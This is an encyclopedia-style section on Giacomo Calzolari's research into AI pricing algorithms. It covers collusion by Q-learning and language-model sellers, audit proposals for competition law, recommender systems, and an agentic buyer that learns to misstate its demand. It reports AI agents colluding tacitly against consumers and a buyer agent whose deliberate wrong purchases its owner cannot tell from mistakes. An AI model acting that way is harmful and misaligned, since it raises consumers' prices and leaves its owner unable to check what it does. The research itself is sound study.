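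In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues cite Kevin Frick's work on the speed problem. Frick used a method that learns a pricing strategy directly as well as estimating its value. The algorithms learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning, without prior information about the market.

Both explanations for high prices have also turned up in simulated financial markets. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found that when others did little random trading, AI traders could earn collusive profits by using strategies in which certain prices triggered a punishment. In other conditions, the profits came from a learning bias that made the algorithms give up too early on aggressive trades that had turned out badly by chance.

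Recent experiments use language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can set prices from written instructions without hundreds of thousands of practice rounds. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues (2026) describe themselves as the first to test such models for collusion, and they found prices above the competitive level. The models may not cooperate as well when they differ from one another. The theoretical model in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that high prices are harder to sustain if one seller is less patient, because that seller has more to gain from undercutting.

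Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, refined the forced price cut and applied it to both kinds of software. They copied a running market, made one seller cheat in the copy by cutting its price, and compared the two versions. Even a seller that cares only about today's profit will lower its price in response, by 29–44% of the rival's cut, and they took this into account. Q-learning algorithms in the 2020 market responded by 130%, and cheating was unprofitable, which supports the original finding. Of nine language models that set prices from instructions alone, only one punished the cheating.

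Tran and Yu then trained a small language model by trial and error. Against a copy of itself, it learned to charge a fixed markup and ignore its rival. Against a rival that copied its last price, it learned to keep prices high but never to punish. Against a rival that kept undercutting it, it learned to match the cuts. Tran and Yu also paired each of the last two versions with a copy of itself. Both earned nearly the full monopoly profit, but only the version trained against the undercutter punished cheating, and it did so in four of nine training runs.

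## What does he say about competition law and markets run by AI?

A month after the pricing experiment appeared in print, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) addressed how the law should respond in *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI*, published in *Science* on 27 November 2020. Joseph Harrington, an American economist who studies cartels, joined them as a fifth author. They argued that if algorithms learned to collude on their own, an authority that found out would have no legal means of stopping them.

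### Testing the pricing rules

People who collude usually talk first, then settle on a pricing rule that includes some punishment for cheating, and finally raise their prices. High prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because a court would have to know the competitive price, which depends on costs and demand that outsiders can seldom measure well. The court can't observe the pricing rule directly either, because it exists only in people's heads. If the threat of a price war deters cheating, no price war occurs, and if one does, the firms can blame it on falling costs or weak demand.

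Courts therefore look for evidence that competitors talked to each other. In 1994 the FBI secretly taped a cartel of lysine producers in a hotel room in Hawaii. The next year, the heads of the auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's planned their collusion in a limousine at Kennedy Airport.

Algorithms that learn to collude by themselves leave no such evidence. To find a violation, a court that requires a "meeting of minds" would also have to decide that software has a mind. The law can still reach people who agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement, as some poster sellers on Amazon did. It can also treat software as a channel for communication. In 2024, for example, the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, alleging that the software let them share confidential information.

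But an authority can test a pricing algorithm in a way it cannot test a manager's thinking. It can put the algorithm in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and watch the response, as Calvano and colleagues did in their own experiment. They proposed that authorities should test pricing rules this way instead of looking for communication.

That would first take a good deal of research, which they set out in three steps. Researchers would create collusion in the laboratory, in realistic simulated markets where they know the competitive price. They would then audit the algorithms to find which features of the pricing rules keep prices high. Finally, they would try to constrain the learning so that algorithms no longer arrive at such rules, much as computer scientists try to keep software from discriminating by race or gender.

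The economists suggested that an auditor look for a temporary price war after a price cut, prices that move in step, and a stronger response to price cuts than to price increases. The last sign may be unreliable, since their own algorithms also punished increases. Prices that move in step are also weak evidence by themselves, because a competing seller will often lower its price when a rival does.

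With a workable test, lawmakers or courts could ban certain pricing algorithms, perhaps under the American law against unfair methods of competition. The economists cited a 2017 case, *U.S. v. Coscia*, as a precedent from financial markets for outlawing programmed trading rules. Alternatively, lawmakers or courts could hold firms liable for whatever their algorithms learn. This would shift the work of monitoring to the firms, which have access to the software, and give them a reason to do it.

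San Francisco has since taken a blunter approach and banned automated rent-setting. A ban that broad also removes algorithms that make markets more competitive, an outcome Calvano and colleagues had wanted to avoid.

### High prices without a threat

The *Science* proposal relies on finding a punishment, but Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can stay high without one.

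In their model, seller A uses a "no-regret" algorithm, a common kind of learning software. Over T rounds, it guarantees that

A's total profit ≥ profit from the best single price in hindsight − r(T),

where r(T) grows more slowly than T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Seller B chooses how to set its prices once A's algorithm is in place.

Suppose two sellers, A and B, have no costs and compete for one customer a day, who will pay up to €10 and buys from the cheaper seller. Prices are in whole euros. Each morning B tosses a coin and charges €10 for heads or €5 for tails, whatever A does. A would earn €4 a day by charging €4 and selling every day, but it earns an average of €4.50 by charging €9 and selling on half the days, so its algorithm settles on €9. B sells on the other days and averages €2.50. The customer pays €7 on average, whereas ordinary competition would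 bring the price down to €1 or €2.

B never looks at A's price, so it can't be threatening to punish A. In the full model, numerical calculations suggest that prices can reach at least 74% of the monopoly level, although the theorems guarantee much less. If A's algorithm meets a stricter standard, B also has a pricing strategy of this kind under which neither seller can gain by switching to another algorithm. This contradicts the view, put forward with the 2020 experiment, that high prices come from either punishment or a failure to maximize profit.

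If B always charged €8, A would learn to charge €7, which keeps B from undercutting A every day. But a competitive seller would respond the same way. A forced price cut lasting one day would barely change what A has learned, so the test in the *Science* article would probably find nothing. The result is a serious objection to that test, but it covers only two sellers and customers who are very sensitive to price.

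Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, developed an audit that doesn't depend on finding a threat. It uses a seller's price and sales data, without access to the software. For each price the seller charged, the auditor estimates whether a different price would have earned more on the same occasions. A competitive seller should show little of this "calibrated regret" because it already responds to the market about as well as it can.

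In the example, A passes and B fails. On the days when B charged €5, A was charging €9, so B would have earned more at €8. If both sellers have to pass, B can't use its coin.

The audit's weakness is that an auditor usually knows only a range for a seller's costs, and the seller passes if its prices look competitive for any cost in that range. A price of €9 looks competitive if the product might cost €8 to make. Hartline and colleagues tested the audit on Q-learning algorithms that had settled on high prices. The audit caught them when the range was narrow, but not when it extended far above the true cost. An authority would then have to investigate costs, and Calvano and colleagues had cited the difficulty of doing so as one reason not to judge prices directly.

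### Petrol stations and ready-made software

Evidence is growing that algorithms raise prices in real markets, but it doesn't show much about how they do it. The best-known study, by Stephanie Assad and three co-authors, examines German petrol stations. In 2020 the *Science* article cited a draft that linked pricing software to a 20–30% increase in the stations' markups over cost. In his slides for an April talk in Toulouse, *AI and Competition in Agentic Markets*, Calzolari (2026) cites the published 2024 version for a 28% increase in margins if rivals adopt the software.

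The finding points to weaker competition, because better forecasts of demand would not obviously make a rival's software so important. However, the researchers had to use other data to infer when stations adopted the software. They also could not tell whether the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts. Much simpler software might have the same effect, since a fixed rule that responds quickly to a rival's price can also keep prices high.

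In *Pricing Algorithms Out of the Box*, Calzolari and Hanspach (2025) studied repricers, the ready-made pricing algorithms sold to online sellers. In the working paper, Calzolari and Hanspach (2024) counted 185 repricers from 130 firms. They included only products that can change prices without a person's approval, and they collected the details from the firms' websites and, where possible, trial accounts.

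Some repricers follow fixed rules. Prisync, for example, can keep a seller's price €5 above its cheapest competitor's, as long as that price is at least €5 above cost. Others are advertised as self-learning, meaning that they experiment with prices and adjust to the response. BQool, for instance, lets the seller choose strategies that favour either turnover or profit per unit. The cheapest repricers cost a few dozen euros a month, while the most advanced may be too expensive for small sellers.

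Product descriptions are good evidence of what is sold, at what price and with what promises, but they cannot show whether a product advertised as AI really learns, which settings sellers choose or what happens to prices afterwards. Calzolari and Hanspach acknowledged these limits, and also that they had no access to the software and did not cover programs that large firms write for their own use.

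The survey still matters for the *Science* proposal. An auditor could read a fixed rule like Prisync's directly from the settings, without simulating a market. Self-learning products would need the full test, and the firms that sell them treat the details as trade secrets.

### His advice on financial markets

In finance, EU law already requires firms that trade by algorithm to notify their national authority, which may ask for details of the algorithm and its strategy. In a study written for the European Parliament in May 2021, Calzolari warned that trading algorithms might learn to collude without leaving any evidence of an agreement, and that the firms using them might not be responsible under existing law.

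He was mostly concerned, though, about stability. Trading algorithms built on similar methods or trained on the same data may all buy or sell at once. They also learn from prices that other algorithms helped to set, so errors can reinforce themselves. And few had been used during a financial crisis. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital started trading with an untested algorithm and lost $440 million in 45 minutes.

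He nevertheless opposed a ban as unworkable. He argued that Europe would lose ground in global finance and its citizens would still face risks from AI run elsewhere. He recommended testing algorithms before use, including under crisis conditions and deliberate attack, and monitoring them afterwards. He also proposed that financial institutions give regulators maps of the outside data, algorithms and cloud services they depend on, which regulators could combine to see where many institutions rely on the same supplier.

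Calzolari wanted independent auditors and doubted that ordinary commercial ones would be adequate. He preferred universities and research centres, which have the necessary skills and a reputation to protect. As a professor he is not a neutral judge of that, but conflicts of interest matter whoever does the auditing. He also advised authorities to examine the results of self-learning algorithms rather than require firms to explain in advance how the algorithms will decide, because that requirement could make them unusable.

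The European Parliament returned to the subject in November 2025. Members voted 426 to 182, with 39 abstentions, for a resolution that calls for human oversight of fully autonomous AI systems in finance, according to the Parliament's *Impact of artificial intelligence on the financial sector*.

### When software recommends the product

Calzolari has also extended his work from sellers' software to the software that shoppers use. In *AI and policy*, Calvano and Calzolari (2025) argued that AI both enlarges old problems for policymakers and creates new ones, and that the new ones need more research and "entirely fresh policy approaches". His simulations of recommender systems and agentic buyers are attempts at that research.

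Recommender systems predict how much a customer would like products they have never tried. The four economists had a working paper on these systems by 2021, and in 2023 they released a CEPR discussion paper on how the systems affect competition, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition*. They created a market of simulated shoppers and products in which shopper i's liking for product j is

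u_ij = θ_i · β_j + ε_ij.

Here θ_i describes the shopper's tastes, β_j describes the product's features, and ε_ij is random variation. The recommender has ratings for only about 1.2% of the possible shopper-product pairs and estimates the rest.

In one version of the market, shoppers inspect products one by one, which takes a little effort each time, and stop when they find one that is good enough. In the other, the system first shows each shopper the product it expects them to like best, and the shopper can buy it or start searching. Sellers set their prices knowing how shoppers choose.

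Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence Algorithmic Recommendation and Competition* that prices were between 7.1% and 15.1% higher with the recommender. The increase was largest when shoppers' tastes differed and smallest when they agreed on which products were better.

An example with invented numbers shows the main reason. Ten people look at a travel guide that they value at €1, €2 and so on up to €10. A seller with no costs earns the most, €30, by charging €5 or €6. If a recommender instead sends the seller ten people who all value the guide at €8 or more, the seller can charge €8 and earn €80. A higher price drives few buyers away because the recommender has selected people who like the guide.

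Calzolari has given different answers about whether shoppers still benefit overall. In his Toulouse slides, the higher prices outweigh the benefits of better matches and less searching. He called this a dilemma because each shopper gains by using the recommender, even though all of them would be better off without it. But in the 2025 slides, shoppers generally gain, with losses in some markets where tastes differ. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence recommendations*, also found that the benefits tend to prevail. So did Calvano (2026), in *AI, Algorithmic Recommendations and Competition*, the abstract for a seminar two months after the Toulouse talk. The price increase is therefore a firmer result than the overall loss to shoppers in the Toulouse slides, and he doesn't explain in the slides why that result differs from the others.

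Giving the recommender more data helps shoppers at first by improving matches, but beyond a certain point the harm from higher prices outweighs this benefit. Banning personal recommendations could still leave shoppers worse off. When Calvano and colleagues made the system recommend the same products to everyone, prices fell, but the matches became so much worse that shoppers lost overall.

### A buyer that misstates its demand

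In the second simulation in the Toulouse talk, software does the buying as well. One agentic buyer faces two Q-learning sellers like those in the 2020 experiment, which learn to collude. The quantity it buys from seller i depends on both prices:

q_i = A − B·p_i + C·p_j.

A standard buyer uses the values of A, B and C that reflect its real preferences. The agentic buyer can choose other values and learns by trial and error which serve it best. It learned to overstate A, which measures overall demand, and B, which measures how strongly it reacts to a seller's own price, but it rarely changed C.

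Another example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose a buyer's true demand from each seller is 10 − 2p_i + p_j. Both sellers charge €4, have no costs and sell 6 units, so each earns €24. If one cuts its price to €3, it sells 8 units and still earns €24, so it has no reason to cut. Now suppose the buyer acts as if its demand were 14 − 3p_i + p_j. At €4 each seller still sells 6 units, but a seller that cuts to €3 sells 9 and earns €27. Because undercutting is now profitable, the sellers can sustain collusion only at a lower price.

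The buyer has to follow through on its bluff. If both sellers come down to €3, it buys 8 units from each, although it really wants only 7. In Calzolari's simulation, the gains outweighed the loss from these extra purchases. Total welfare, the buyer's benefit plus the sellers' profits, rose by 10.8%, and the shortfall from full efficiency fell from 18.76% to 9.99%. The buyer took most of the gain, but the sellers' profits did not fall, because lower prices brought more sales.

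Ichihashi and Smolin (2025), in *Buyer-Optimal Algorithmic Recommendations*, reached a similar conclusion using a theoretical model of one buyer and one seller. In the model, the best algorithm for the buyer exaggerates its sensitivity to price, which leads the seller to charge less. The agreement is reassuring because their result doesn't depend on Q-learning or collusion.

Both models give the buyer influence over the price it pays. A single shopper has almost none when a seller charges everyone the same price. Calzolari expects this to change as software on both sides negotiates individual deals, turning mass markets into "markets of one". He also simulated such a negotiation between one agentic buyer and one agentic seller. Both misstated their preferences, yet they very often reached a fully efficient deal, and when they did, the buyer got the larger share.

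The simulation also assumes that the agentic buyer knows its owner's preferences perfectly. Calzolari acknowledged sidestepping this problem, known as value alignment, and listed it first among topics for future research. The assumption is a large one because the software buys the wrong quantities on purpose, and an owner who looked only at the purchases would have trouble telling a successful bluff from a mistake about their preferences.

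Real shopping agents may also have weaknesses that sellers can exploit. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated agents with biases that researchers had measured in language models. Platforms learned to exploit these biases through how they ranked products, and sellers through how they described them. Without communicating, platforms and sellers together did more than twice the harm to consumers that they would have done if their strategies had worked independently.
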